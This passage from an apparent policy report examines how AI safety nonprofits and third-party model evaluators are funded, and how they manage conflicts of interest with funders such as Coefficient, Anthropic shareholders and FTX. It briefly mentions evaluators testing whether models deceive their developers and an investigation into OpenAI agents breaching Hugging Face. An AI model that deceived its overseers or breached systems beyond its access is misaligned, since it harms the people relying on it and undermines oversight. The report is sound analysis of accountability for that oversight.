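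Funders and grantees also share people. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021 and now works at Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president. Less senior researchers may work for a grantee one year and assess grants the next. Coefficient also helps start organizations that it thinks should exist, and it closed an open call for proposals partly to free up staff for that work. Founders it recruits probably share its view of what matters before getting any grant.

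None of this means that Coefficient has bad judgement. It supported AI safety when few other foundations would, and a nonprofit that turned down its money might have to take an AI company's instead. Transformer quotes Coefficient as conceding that it holds "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and asking others to "correct our blind spots and make new bets". A grantee can protect itself a little by asking for unrestricted money over several years, making sure someone other than the founder knows the programme officer, and insisting on a grant agreement that gives the funder no power to approve or delay publications.

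### How far the money rests on Anthropic

Developer-linked money means money or goods from AI companies, their employees, or donors whose wealth depends on those companies. Some of the field's largest donors are in the last group, though public records do not show how much their wealth depends on AI companies.

Moskovitz and Tuna were early investors in Anthropic, and their stake is now worth billions of dollars. They moved it into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally from selling it, according to a New York Times article excerpted in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit.

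Good Ventures, where Moskovitz and Tuna hold two of the three board seats, may or may not have received the Anthropic shares. If it did, its tax return for the year to June 2025 should show them, because US private foundations have to list their investments. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*, a summary of the foundation's tax filings, shows assets of $7.94 billion in June 2024, before the transfer. Even a $2 billion stake would equal about a quarter of that, so the couple's capacity to give now depends noticeably on Anthropic's share price, whoever holds the shares.

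Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, so some of his wealth is probably tied to the company too. Neither donor necessarily wants grantees to go easy on Anthropic, and Moskovitz told the Times that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down and stop racing. But a grantee would know that publishing something damaging enough to lower the share price would reduce its own donors' wealth.

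Anthropic's flotation in November 2026 turned paper wealth into money that people can soon give away. The company's seven co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. Transformer estimated that this pledge would be worth $37.8 billion in early 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) puts the pledge at $112 billion at the flotation price. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so little of the expected money has arrived.

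Anthropic has also committed 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). Those shares would be worth about $75 billion at the flotation's $1.5 trillion valuation. The board can add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. The fund might make large donations to traditional nonprofits, and Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. But the fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so a nonprofit should treat a grant from it as a grant from Anthropic.

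Anthropic also matches its employees' charitable gifts. The cost was large enough to appear in figures for prospective investors, as Weinberg, in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, reported. A nonprofit that refuses company money but accepts gifts from employees therefore needs a rule on matching. Without one, a cheque from a sympathetic engineer could bring a contribution from the engineer's employer. (Some evaluators refuse much of this money, under rules that vary a good deal.)

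The new donors could free grantees from relying on Coefficient, though many of them may ask Coefficient where to give, since it advises people who want to give more than $250,000 a year. They could equally leave the field relying on the shares of one company, Anthropic. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, has projected that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Stan points out that this would make independent scrutiny of AI companies depend on how highly investors value them. Coefficient is already enlarging the field partly because it expects this money, so a fall in share prices would affect its grantees even if they had never taken money from Anthropic.

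### FTX and Effective Ventures

The field has lost a large donor before. In February 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, launched a grantmaking programme called the Future Fund. By that autumn the fund had committed around $160 million to AI safety and other causes. FTX had also invested $500 million in Anthropic, according to Fortune (2025). In November 2022 FTX went bankrupt, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The Future Fund's staff resigned together, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. Groups that had budgeted for the money did not get it, and some that had already been paid faced demands to return the money.

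Effective Ventures was especially exposed. It consisted of two charities, one British and one American, which legally housed projects such as the Centre for Effective Altruism and the careers service 80,000 Hours. Nick Beckstead ran the Future Fund and was a trustee of both charities. The philosopher William MacAskill was an unpaid adviser to the fund and a trustee of the British charity. Both men helped give away a donor's money while owing a duty of loyalty to a charity that received some of it.

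After the collapse, Beckstead and MacAskill recused themselves from decisions about FTX. The British board had only five trustees, which left three to deal with the bankruptcy and the regulator. One of those three made grants for Open Philanthropy, another major donor. Supporters of the charity argued publicly over whether recusal was enough. Some wanted the two men to take leave or resign, because trustees need the community's trust whether or not they did anything wrong. Others thought it unfair to remove people before anyone had shown they were at fault. A larger board could have put both men on leave while it investigated whether they were.

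The two charities hired the law firm Mintz to investigate their relationship with FTX. In December 2023 Effective Ventures announced that Mintz had found no evidence that anyone at the charities knew of the fraud, but it did not publish the full report. It also announced that it had paid the FTX estate $26,786,503, the full amount the two charities had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

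The Charity Commission opened a statutory inquiry into the British charity in December 2022. It said at the time that it had no sign of wrongdoing by the trustees but wanted to know whether they were protecting the charity's assets and managing conflicts of interest. It later concluded that they had acted quickly and diligently after the collapse and had met their legal duties.

These findings leave open how well the charities had vetted FTX beforehand. TIME reported in March 2023 that, years earlier, former colleagues of Bankman-Fried had warned several leading figures in effective altruism, including Beckstead and MacAskill, about his honesty and management at his trading firm. The warnings did not concern the later fraud at FTX. A formal check on a donor this important would have included asking people who had worked with him, and someone other than the two trustees would have weighed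 the answers. It would be unreasonable to expect a charity to have uncovered the fraud, since professional investors missed it too.

Beckstead and MacAskill left the boards in 2023. Effective Ventures recruited new trustees, stopped having the same people on both boards, and strengthened its rules on donor checks, conflicts of interest and whistleblowing. It also decided to turn its projects into independent organizations. That makes one donor's collapse less likely to threaten all of them at once, although each project now needs its own competent board.

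### Vetting a donor

The amount of checking should depend on the size of the gift. Nobody needs to investigate a stranger who gives $200 online. A small nonprofit might set its threshold at 5% of annual income and take these steps for anything larger:

1. Find out which legal entity will pay. Some Future Fund grants came from companies other than FTX's charity, sometimes with no obvious connection to it. A grantee should get a written explanation for any such arrangement.
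2. Find out how the donor made the money and what could destroy it. A fortune in one young company's shares is risky even if the company is honest.
3. Search court records, sanctions lists and the press, then talk to people who used to work with the donor.
4. List every tie between the donor and the nonprofit's directors and senior staff. Anyone with a close tie should stay out of the decision.
5. Put the terms in writing, including the payment dates, any restrictions, and what happens if the donor wants to withdraw.
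6. Have the board decide on gifts large enough to create dependence, and record its reasons. It should repeat the checks every year while the money keeps coming.

When a donor goes bankrupt, US federal law lets the bankruptcy trustee try to recover certain payments from the previous two years, and state laws often cover a longer period. A nonprofit that spends a gift as soon as it arrives may have to repay it out of other donors' money. If the donor's fortune is new and hard to verify, it is safer to spend the gift gradually and hire only with money already received.

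Anthropic is a different case from FTX. Jeff Kaufman, a longtime donor in effective altruism, argued in Transformer that nobody would claw back gifts of legitimately earned Anthropic shares even if the AI industry collapsed. That seems right. But future gifts could still shrink or stop, and a grantee that had hired staff because of a pledge would still have to pay them, just as one that had relied on FTX would.

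### Vetting a grantee

The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit that campaigns on AI and other large-scale risks, made the opposite mistake. In January 2023 the Swedish magazine Expo, which investigates the far right, reported that the institute had offered $100,000 to a foundation behind Nya Dagbladet, a far-right online newspaper. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, had signed a letter of intent, and his brother had written for the newspaper.

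The institute withdrew the offer before any money changed hands and before Expo published its story. It said that it would never knowingly support extremists, and it denied favouritism. Its later checks worked, but they came after the president had signed an offer. The most useful check, reading the newspaper, was also one of the easiest. Because of the family connection, somebody should have done that early and made sure that someone other than Tegmark was handling the application.

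A funder should establish who legally controls the applicant and read what the applicant publishes, in the original language. The funder should ask its own staff about ties to the applicant and speak to at least one knowledgeable person whom the applicant did not suggest. Then it should check that someone can keep accounts and that the board can stop a misuse of the money. No one should sign a letter until these checks are done, because the letter alone can lend the applicant credibility. The quality of the research needs a separate assessment.

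Funders in this field are trying to move faster. A typical Coefficient grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the lead investigator. Coefficient approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute 12 days after first discussing it. Tsimerman has a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, so establishing who he was would not have taken long. Approving a grant to an unfamiliar foundation abroad that quickly would be riskier. When only two people approve a grant, it also matters more that neither is a friend of the applicant. A funder can still move quickly by paying a small first instalment and finishing its checks before paying the rest.

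### Funders on grantee boards

Large donors often sit on the boards of American nonprofits, as investors routinely do at companies they back. A funder with a seat can ask questions before a decision is made instead of reading about it in a progress report, so it may attach fewer restrictions to its money. Its representative may also be the only director the founder fears, as on the five-seat board described earlier.

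The comparison with investors is limited because shareholders mostly want the same thing, a higher return, and can easily tell whether they got it, while a charity and its funder may disagree about what counts as success. Directors owe their loyalty to the charity whoever pays their salary, and the Charity Commission tells trustees that their role is not to serve the interests of funders. A grantmaker is supposed to compare the charity impartially with everything else the money could support. Someone who helps write a charity's proposal as a director and then recommends funding it as a grantmaker therefore has conflicting duties.

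A grantmaker with a stake in an applicant has a conflict of interest, although some argue that there is none because recommending good organizations is the grantmaker's job. A single donor who knows about the arrangement can consent to it, but a fund that collects from thousands of people has no practical way of asking them.

A funder's share of board seats also matters. A funder with one seat out of seven gets information but not control. If the funder's staff, former staff and close allies hold most of the seats, the charity is in effect a subsidiary and misleads the public by presenting itself as independent.

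A small AI safety nonprofit should usually give a funder a board observer, who receives the board papers and can speak but has no vote. Moskovitz had this kind of role at Anthropic. The observer should leave the room when the board discusses its relationship with the funder, including whether to seek money elsewhere. If the funder insists on a vote, it should have only one, and its representative should not help recommend grants to the nonprofit.

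### When the same donors pay for research, advocacy and journalism

Weiss-Blatt and others object that one pool of donors pays the researchers who identify a danger, the advocates who demand laws against it and the journalists who report on both. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has cited her work in making a similar charge. If they are right, three sources that look independent to a reader could all be repeating one opinion.

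The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism is the clearest case. In October 2026 it announced that it would give out at least $10 million by the end of 2027. The money is for newsrooms, media ventures and series about AI, according to Roush (2026) in *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*. The first grants went to two projects at the US broadcaster NPR: $480,000 for a video podcast called *Machine Gods* and $250,000 for a desk covering AI, politics and money. Tarbell had committed only about $400,000 in the previous four years, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*. Tarbell's own money comes mostly from Coefficient. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a page in a database of AI safety grants, lists $26.0 million in grants to Tarbell since 2022, including $23.1 million (89%) from Coefficient and another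 8% from Tallinn.

Tarbell's executive director, Cillian Crosson, replied that it maintains two firewalls, one between donors and Tarbell's work and another between Tarbell and the newsrooms it funds. Tarbell discloses donors who give more than $10,000 and asks partner newsrooms to disclose the support they receive. Its fellows keep control of their reporting. Kevin Roose, one of the podcast's hosts, said that Tarbell had not interfered with editorial decisions when his co-host worked with it. OpenAI has also funded journalism programmes, so the practice is not limited to the safety movement.

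There is some evidence that the firewalls hold. Tarbell publishes Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, and Transformer still printed Elmore's accusation against Coefficient and disclosed its own funding in the same article. But even when a firewall protects individual stories, funders can help decide which subjects get covered. Tarbell's priorities include reporting on frontier AI companies and on how those companies and allied political groups influence regulation. Those subjects are worthwhile, but a grant to investigate AI companies gives a newsroom more reporters for that work and no extra ones for investigating AI safety nonprofits or their donors.

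Tarbell's rules also have a gap. They bar corporate contributions from frontier AI companies and personal donations from those companies' employees, but not donations from their investors, who have included Tallinn.

A nonprofit cannot fix this by itself, but it can stop adding to the problem by disclosing shared funders whenever it cites an ally's research or appears in coverage that its own donors paid for. Funders could help by giving some journalism money to an intermediary that is free to choose its own subjects, including the funders themselves.

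### If the main donor leaves

Suppose a nonprofit receives and spends $3 million a year, or $250,000 a month, and one donor provides 70% of the income. If that donor leaves and the nonprofit neither cuts spending nor replaces the income, it runs a deficit of $175,000 a month. A reserve of $1.5 million, equal to six months of normal spending, would cover that deficit for about 8.6 months.

The nonprofit can extend its reserve to 15 months by cutting spending 30%, to $175,000 a month, which reduces its monthly loss to $100,000. But the other donors may also leave, either because they followed the main donor's judgement or because they all held the same shares. The table shows how many months the money would last, excluding redundancy pay and other costs of shrinking.

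| Reserve | No cuts, other donors stay | 30% cut at once, other donors stay | No cuts, other donors leave too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 months ($750,000) | 4.3 | 7.5 | 3 |
| 6 months ($1.5 million) | 8.6 | 15 | 6 |
| 12 months ($3 million) | 17.1 | 30 | 12 |

Without a reserve, a 30% cut is not enough. The nonprofit would have to cut its spending by 70% immediately and keep only about six of its 20 staff. If the other donors stay, a final grant from the departing donor equal to six months of its payments would add six months to every figure without cuts and 10.5 months to every figure with the 30% cut. A grantee should ask for a promise of a final grant when it negotiates the original one, because it will have little bargaining power once the donor has decided to leave.

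The reserve has to last long enough for the nonprofit to find other money. Lightcone Commons set a deadline of 23 August for its first round and planned to announce its recommendations on 23 October. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 rounds closed between April and July, with recommendations due between September and November. A nonprofit that just missed a deadline could easily wait six months or more, and would use up a three-month reserve before then unless it made cuts.

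A six-month reserve is therefore a sensible minimum for a group this dependent on one donor. The money has to be unrestricted, since the group cannot legally use a project grant to pay the rent after the project ends. The board should also recalculate the reserve whenever the budget grows. If the nonprofit accepts a larger grant and doubles its spending without adding to its savings, a reserve that would have lasted six months will last three.

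## Managing conflicts of interest when assessing AI companies

A financial or personal tie is a conflict of interest when it could bias someone's judgement on a matter they have to decide. For example, a tester may hope to work for the company under test, or a director may need that company to grant access again next year. Financial reserves help an evaluator cope with losing a donor, but they don't address these conflicts.

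Conflicts of interest in assessing AI companies became a public issue in autumn 2026. In September Anthropic committed to stronger outside assessment of its models and safety practices. It also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. By mid-October a METR team was getting employee-like access, as Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). That made METR an embedded evaluator, meaning a third party whose staff work inside an AI company with such access. Evaluators learn more this way, but they also come to depend more on the people they are assessing.

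### Prohibit, recuse or disclose

An evaluator can prohibit a tie to a company, for example by refusing the company's money. It can recuse the person who has the tie, which means keeping that person out of the relevant work or decision. Or it can disclose the tie and let readers judge for themselves.

Disclosure is the easiest way to manage a conflict of interest, and it works best when it is specific and easy to find. METR (2026) opened its summary of an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 with a note that the agreement was unpaid and that Anthropic could review and edit the text. Disclosure is usually enough when readers can check the work, as when a former Google employee publishes a test that anyone can rerun. But much of the evidence about AI companies is confidential. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted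 most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers who know about a conflict but cannot see the evidence cannot tell how far to discount the findings.

Recusal is enough when only one person has a conflict and the others can do the assessment without them. It works badly when that person is the boss, because the staff still know about the boss's ties to the company they are assessing. It does not work when the whole organization has the conflict, for example because the company is its largest donor. Recusal can also be impractical for small groups. If a team of ten recuses its two specialists in a subject, it may have nobody left who can run the test.

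Prohibition is best kept for ties that affect everyone at the evaluator, or that are so strong that no sensible reader would trust the result, such as a bonus for a favourable finding. Prohibiting a tie deprives the evaluator of money or people it could have used, so it makes little sense for minor ties.

METR's conflict of interest policy, quoted in Joe Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), has a useful test for choosing between these tools. Staff write down in full every potential conflict on a risk assessment and what the people concerned contributed. They then ask whether a reasonable person outside METR who read this would trust the assessment materially less. The test's weakness is that METR's own staff have to imagine the outsider's answer, which a director from outside the field could give directly.

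### What AEF-1 requires

AEF-1, in full *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, is the closest thing evaluators have to a common rulebook. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve research organizations, published it in December 2025. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, founded and chairs the Forum, according to its *Governance* page, and METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) notes that its staff contributed to the standard. Evaluators therefore wrote the rules for their own work, which they know better than anyone, but they also know which rules would be awkward for them.

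Under Section 2.2, the company whose system is being tested must not have exercised organizational or financial control over the evaluator. A company therefore cannot have its own subsidiary test its models and present the result as independent under AEF-1. Less direct influence is harder to classify. An evaluator that gets 40% of its income from one company might act as if that company owned it, even though it doesn't.

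Section 2.3 requires evaluators to publish and follow a conflict of interest policy for their independent evaluations. It lets each evaluator decide much of what the policy says, so two evaluators can both comply while treating the same kind of tie to an AI company differently.

Section 2.4 requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts clearly, and a checklist breaks this requirement into specific questions. These include whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the company under test or a direct competitor, and whether a competitor holds equity in the evaluator. The standard also covers shares in AI companies held directly by the evaluator's staff or by their spouses, partners or dependants. It excludes shares held through a diversified fund, where one company's performance makes little difference.

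Of these clauses, only section 2.2 prohibits a tie. An evaluator whose tester also had a job at a rival company could meet the disclosure requirement by reporting that job, but would have to use its own policy to decide whether the tester should stay on the project.

The Forum asked for more in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It wanted no frontier AI company to own or govern an embedded evaluator or have other significant commercial ties with it, and no evaluator to accept rewards that depend on its findings. It also called for funding that evaluators could rely on after an unflattering report. More than 100 people had signed by publication, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Transluce's chief executive and a member of METR's policy staff. The letter is not binding, although the Forum says that METR, Transluce and the biosecurity group SecureBio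 have made early use of AEF-1.

Anthropic defines an independent evaluator as one that holds no equity in the company it evaluates and does not depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is difficult for an embedded evaluator, which needs the company's computers, documents and staff every working day.

### How METR, Transluce and Apollo handle money

METR refuses money from AI companies, as well as donations made by their employees or at those employees' direction. That wording should also cover donations that an employee asks a foundation to make. METR was once open to gifts from individual employees if the donors were not senior decision-makers and such gifts stayed below half of its funding. It argues that independent funding leaves it free to pursue the most promising research and helps keep that research accurate. The rule is expensive because METR competes for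 researchers with companies that pay far more than a charity can, and Anthropic's employees are about to become some of the field's largest donors.

METR does accept free model access in the form of tokens, the units AI companies use to measure and sell use of their models. It uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Free access for a particular test is hard to object to, since an evaluator has to run a model to test it, but free tokens for everyday engineering are a subsidy. If ten researchers each used $400 worth a day for 250 days, the company would be saving METR $1 million a year, and it could stop at any time. METR's ban also leaves out investors, as the Tarbell Center's rules do, so Jaan Tallinn's money can reach METR through the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

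Transluce relies on disclosure. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, employees of OpenAI supplied 6% of Transluce's 2025 revenue and employees of Anthropic supplied 32%. These were all unrestricted gifts from the employees' own holdings, and the companies gave nothing. Transluce refuses money that would give a funder editorial control or put a subject off limits, and it holds no shares in AI developers. It may charge companies for evaluations but had not done so by November 2026, when it last updated the policy.

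There is a reasonable case for this approach, since an employee's gift is not a gift from the employer, some employees give to evaluators because they worry about what their own company is building, and unrestricted gifts come with no instructions. But a damaging report on Anthropic could upset people who supply about a third of Transluce's revenue, and could reduce the value of the shares that fund their gifts. The 38% total probably understates the link to developers, because Transluce counts donors as employees only if they worked for a developer when they gave. Someone who left Anthropic in June and donated the proceeds of Anthropic shares in July would not count, nor would an investor. It would also help to know how many donors make up the 32%, because three people could withdraw their support much more easily than sixty.

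Apollo Research, an evaluator known for testing whether AI models deceive their developers, charges companies market rates. Charging fees means that a wealthy company, rather than a charity's donors, pays for checking its product. A market price is also less likely than a generous one to be a disguised reward. Accountants are also paid by the companies they audit, but an accounting firm can have thousands of clients, while an evaluator has perhaps half a dozen possible ones, so losing one could be a disaster. Anyone relying on a paid evaluation should find out whether the evaluator is a charity or has owners who can take profits, since owners lose money personally when a customer leaves.

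In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research reported taking steps toward becoming an embedded evaluator. Its website also promotes a product called Watcher. If a company that Apollo assessed became a major Watcher customer, Apollo would have the kind of outside business that the Forum, in its letter, tells embedded evaluators to avoid.

METR's ban on cash is the safer rule for an evaluator whose evidence will mostly stay private. METR could improve the rule by publishing figures, as Transluce does, and stating each year what its free tokens would have cost.

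### The criticisms of autumn 2026

Some White House officials and AI executives think evaluators are too close to the leading AI companies, Curi reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) for Axios. Her clearest example came from the investigation into how OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. His board service therefore didn't overlap with the investigation, but discussions about a board seat normally begin before the appointment, and the reply doesn't establish when these began. Routinely asking staff about pending appointments, including their spouses', would have settled this in advance.

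AI companies and safety officials also told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier companies are well suited to judging what models can do. This is a good reason to let evaluators hire former Anthropic employees, but a weaker reason to let those employees assess Anthropic in their first year, and it does not justify anyone negotiating for a job there during an assessment. The White House favours letting the industry police itself, which would give the work to people with much stronger conflicts.

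In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), researcher Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1, at about 19 pages, still misses things that shorter policies in medicine and science have covered for years.

Bak-Coleman's best point is that AEF-1 asks only about simultaneous employment, so someone can leave a company on Friday, start assessing it on Monday and truthfully answer "no". PNAS, a general science journal, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman cites a researcher who left OpenAI for METR and was credited on a METR report evaluating OpenAI, although the report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention the former job. Another researcher had consulted for OpenAI on GPT-4o and later co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating that model. Neither case shows that anyone softened a finding, and former employees can also be unusually hard on their old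 companies. Readers should still have been told of the connection where they would look for it.

The checklist question about simultaneous employment also misses future jobs. The checklist for METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic recorded no simultaneous employment, although one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. Bak-Coleman's source for this is METR's own list of disclosures in the report. To its credit, METR told readers about a conflict the question did not cover, which shows that AEF-1's general duty to disclose potential conflicts, or METR's own policy, can catch what the specific questions miss. Disclosure was still the wrong remedy for that conflict, because a person negotiating a salary with a company has a strong reason not to annoy it, and readers could not see most of the evidence the team had weighed.

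Bak-Coleman points out that section 2.2 bars control by the company under test but not by its rivals, so OpenAI could in principle control an evaluator of Anthropic's models. His example is Goodfire, which OpenAI announced as an embedded assessor in November 2026 and in which Anthropic had invested in April 2025. He adds that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Two American heart associations address this problem in medicine by allowing guideline panellists with ties to the maker of a competing drug to join the discussion but not to vote on the affected recommendations. The Forum partly closes the gap in its letter by objecting to ownership or governance by any frontier AI company, though a minority stake like Anthropic's could still be allowed.

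Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 is lenient about relatives and friends, and that it does not require evaluators to disclose their donors' stakes in AI companies. The second objection matters more, because an evaluator that takes no money from Anthropic can still depend on donors whose giving is tied to Anthropic's share price, such as Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Bak-Coleman asks readers to imagine oil company investors funding a climate charity that in turn funds inspectors of those companies. Many people would distrust those inspectors even if they were honest. Bak-Coleman's maps of shared donors and staff do not show that a donor has ever changed a finding, though, and he says his argument is about structure and public trust.

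In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026), who writes an AI newsletter, argues that it is not. The article starts from METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated people at a client firm would generally have a conflict of interest and be unable to audit it. METR could rent a different office, though it has few ways to remove friendships from a small field.

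Gyges's other objections vary in strength:

- METR has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands. This is true, but it is a limit on what METR can examine and would remain one if nobody at METR had ever met anyone from Anthropic. It also pulls against the complaint about funding, since an evaluator that refuses more donors will hire fewer people.
- Free tokens are worth money even if METR never sells them. This is right, and so far METR has dealt with it only by disclosing that it accepts them.
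- METR received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone knew where the money would end up but concedes that this is unprovable. METR's supporters also include the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation, which are not part of the AI safety movement.
- Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it wants. This is the hardest objection to answer, because a conflict of interest policy cannot give an evaluator the legal right to stay. Bak-Coleman likewise argues that AEF-1 cannot stop the hope of future access from influencing a present finding.

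Gyges goes too far in accusing Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a malicious lie for citing bank supervisors as a precedent for embedded evaluators. The comparison is poor because bank supervisors have legal authority, but that is not evidence of bad faith. Gyges also blames METR for not correcting the comparison, though METR has tried to prevent this kind of confusion before. In an older statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight, and that nobody should think it had audited GPT-4 or Claude. Its role has grown since then, and an equally plain statement about its work inside Anthropic would be useful.

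### What medicine measured

Nobody has measured how much ties to AI companies change evaluators' findings. Medicine has a much longer record of company-funded research. In 2017, Andreas Lundh and colleagues brought much of it together in a review for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* covers 75 papers that compared drug and device studies sponsored by the manufacturer with studies that had other sponsors.

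Manufacturer-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independently sponsored ones to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If each result appeared in 50 of 100 independently sponsored studies, we would expect about 64 of 100 manufacturer-sponsored studies to report that the product worked and about 67 to reach a favourable conclusion. The data on harmful side effects were too sparse to show whether sponsorship made a difference to what studies reported.

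The usual checks on study quality did not explain the gap. Manufacturers' studies did about as well as the others on most of these checks, and better on blinding (keeping patients or doctors from knowing who gets which treatment). But their conclusions agreed less often with their own results. An evaluator's careful methods section is therefore weak evidence that its ties to a company did not bias its work. Bias could still enter through the choice of what to test or through the sentence that sums up an ambiguous result, which is often all that reaches the press.

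The comparison is limited because the review covers companies paying directly for studies of their own products, and a drug company may also design the trial and choose what to compare its drug with. Apollo's fees resemble this arrangement more than METR's donations do, and a donation from someone who happens to own Anthropic shares resembles it even less. Manufacturers may also mainly sponsor trials of products they already have reason to think will work, which would explain some of the difference without any bias.

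AI safety evaluators also face pressure to report alarming results. Many of their donors give because they believe AI is dangerous, and an alarming result attracts attention and perhaps money. A reassuring result, on the other hand, could please the company being assessed. These pressures will not reliably cancel out, so an evaluator should ask both people who doubt the danger and people who fear it to review its drafts.

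### One evaluator with four ties

Suppose a nonprofit is evaluating an AI company's new model. The nonprofit's lead tester is discussing a job at the company, and the tester's sister owns shares in it. The nonprofit's main donor also owns shares, and the company supplies free tokens for the evaluation and for the nonprofit's other research.

The table compares AEF-1 and Transluce's policy with the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' disclosure form, which many medical journals use. Authors fill it in to report most kinds of outside interest over the previous 36 months.

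| Tie | AEF-1 | Transluce's policy | Medical editors' form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester's job talks | No specific question, but a general duty to disclose potential conflicts | Tester must report them; managers decide between recusal and closer supervision | No specific question; would go under "other" interests |
| Sister's shares | No specific question, but the same general duty | Tester must report a potential conflict; recusal is compulsory only for shares of a spouse, partner or dependant | No specific question; would go under "other" interests |
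| Donor's stock | No specific question | No specific rule; counts gifts from developers and their current employees only | Author must name the donor but not what the donor owns |
| Free tokens | Allowed unless they give the company financial control; the general duty applies | Allowed; must appear in any research that used them | Author must disclose them as support for the work |

None of these rules would automatically remove the tester from the project, and all of them rely on the tester to disclose conflicts. The medical form does little better than AEF-1 on these four ties, although it would catch a recent job or consulting contract that AEF-1's employment question misses. Some journals, such as *Nature*, also ask authors to declare employment they anticipate. So Bak-Coleman is right that disclosures should look back several years, but copying a typical medical journal's rules would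 not fix everything he complains about.

The nonprofit should take the tester off the project as soon as the job talks become serious, without waiting for the tester to accept an offer. An unsolicited message from a recruiter should not count if the tester declines it promptly, because a company could otherwise get an evaluator's best people removed by contacting them. The nonprofit should appoint a different lead tester if the sister's shares are worth enough to matter to her and the tester knows about them. It should disclose the donor's stock in its report if it knows of the holding, and it should keep the donor away from the draft. It should also publish the value of the tokens and pay for any it uses on unrelated work.

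An evaluator should also consider the four ties together. Readers might accept any one of them, but few would trust a report from an organization that had all four. Recusing the lead tester would remove two of them.

### Changing who pays

Even with better policies, evaluators would still rely on donors they cannot fully vet or companies they are supposed to judge. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier AI companies pay into a shared AI Assessment Fund, on the grounds that philanthropy is too unpredictable and too small to support this work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring together the founding members and provide the initial funding.

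Suppose five companies each pay $20 million a year into a fund, and the fund hires an evaluator for $5 million. If the evaluator publishes a harsh report on one of them, that company accounts for only a fifth of the evaluator's fee and cannot cancel the contract on its own. The arrangement protects the evaluator only if people outside the companies choose who gets the work and the companies cannot withhold their next payment. An industry body is poorly suited to run such a fund because all five companies might prefer evaluators who are easy to deal with, and together they would have more power over the evaluators than any single customer has now. A company could also refuse to join.

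Even when funding is pooled, companies can still choose their evaluators. Anthropic chose METR, for example, although METR takes no money from it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims still rest on the companies' own evaluations or on evaluators they select. It proposes an independent body to fund and accredit evaluators. If that body also assigned evaluators to companies, evaluators would have less reason to worry about being invited back. It could also take over writing conflict rules from the evaluators' own Forum. The EU's AI Office has held a workshop on how qualified and independent outside evaluators should be, the subject of the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

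Governments could also pay evaluators directly, as they already do on a small scale. METR has its contract with the European AI Office and lists the UK's AI Security Institute among its funders. Unlike a donor, a government can also legally require companies to give evaluators access, which would answer Gyges's objection that Anthropic can turn METR away. But governments have their own reasons to want a particular answer. A government that is counting on its country's AI companies to beat foreign rivals may not welcome a finding that their best model is unsafe, and a new administration can cancel its predecessor's contracts. An evaluator funded by two or three governments and a range of donors would be harder to pressure than one that relied on a single source.

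A tester who wants a job at Anthropic has the same conflict of interest no matter who pays for the assessment. A common fund could at least require testers to wait, perhaps a year, before joining a company they have assessed. An evaluator that imposed this rule alone would struggle to compete for staff with evaluators that didn't, but a fund could write the rule into every contract and pay testers extra for accepting it.

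## Agreeing terms of access and publication with AI companies

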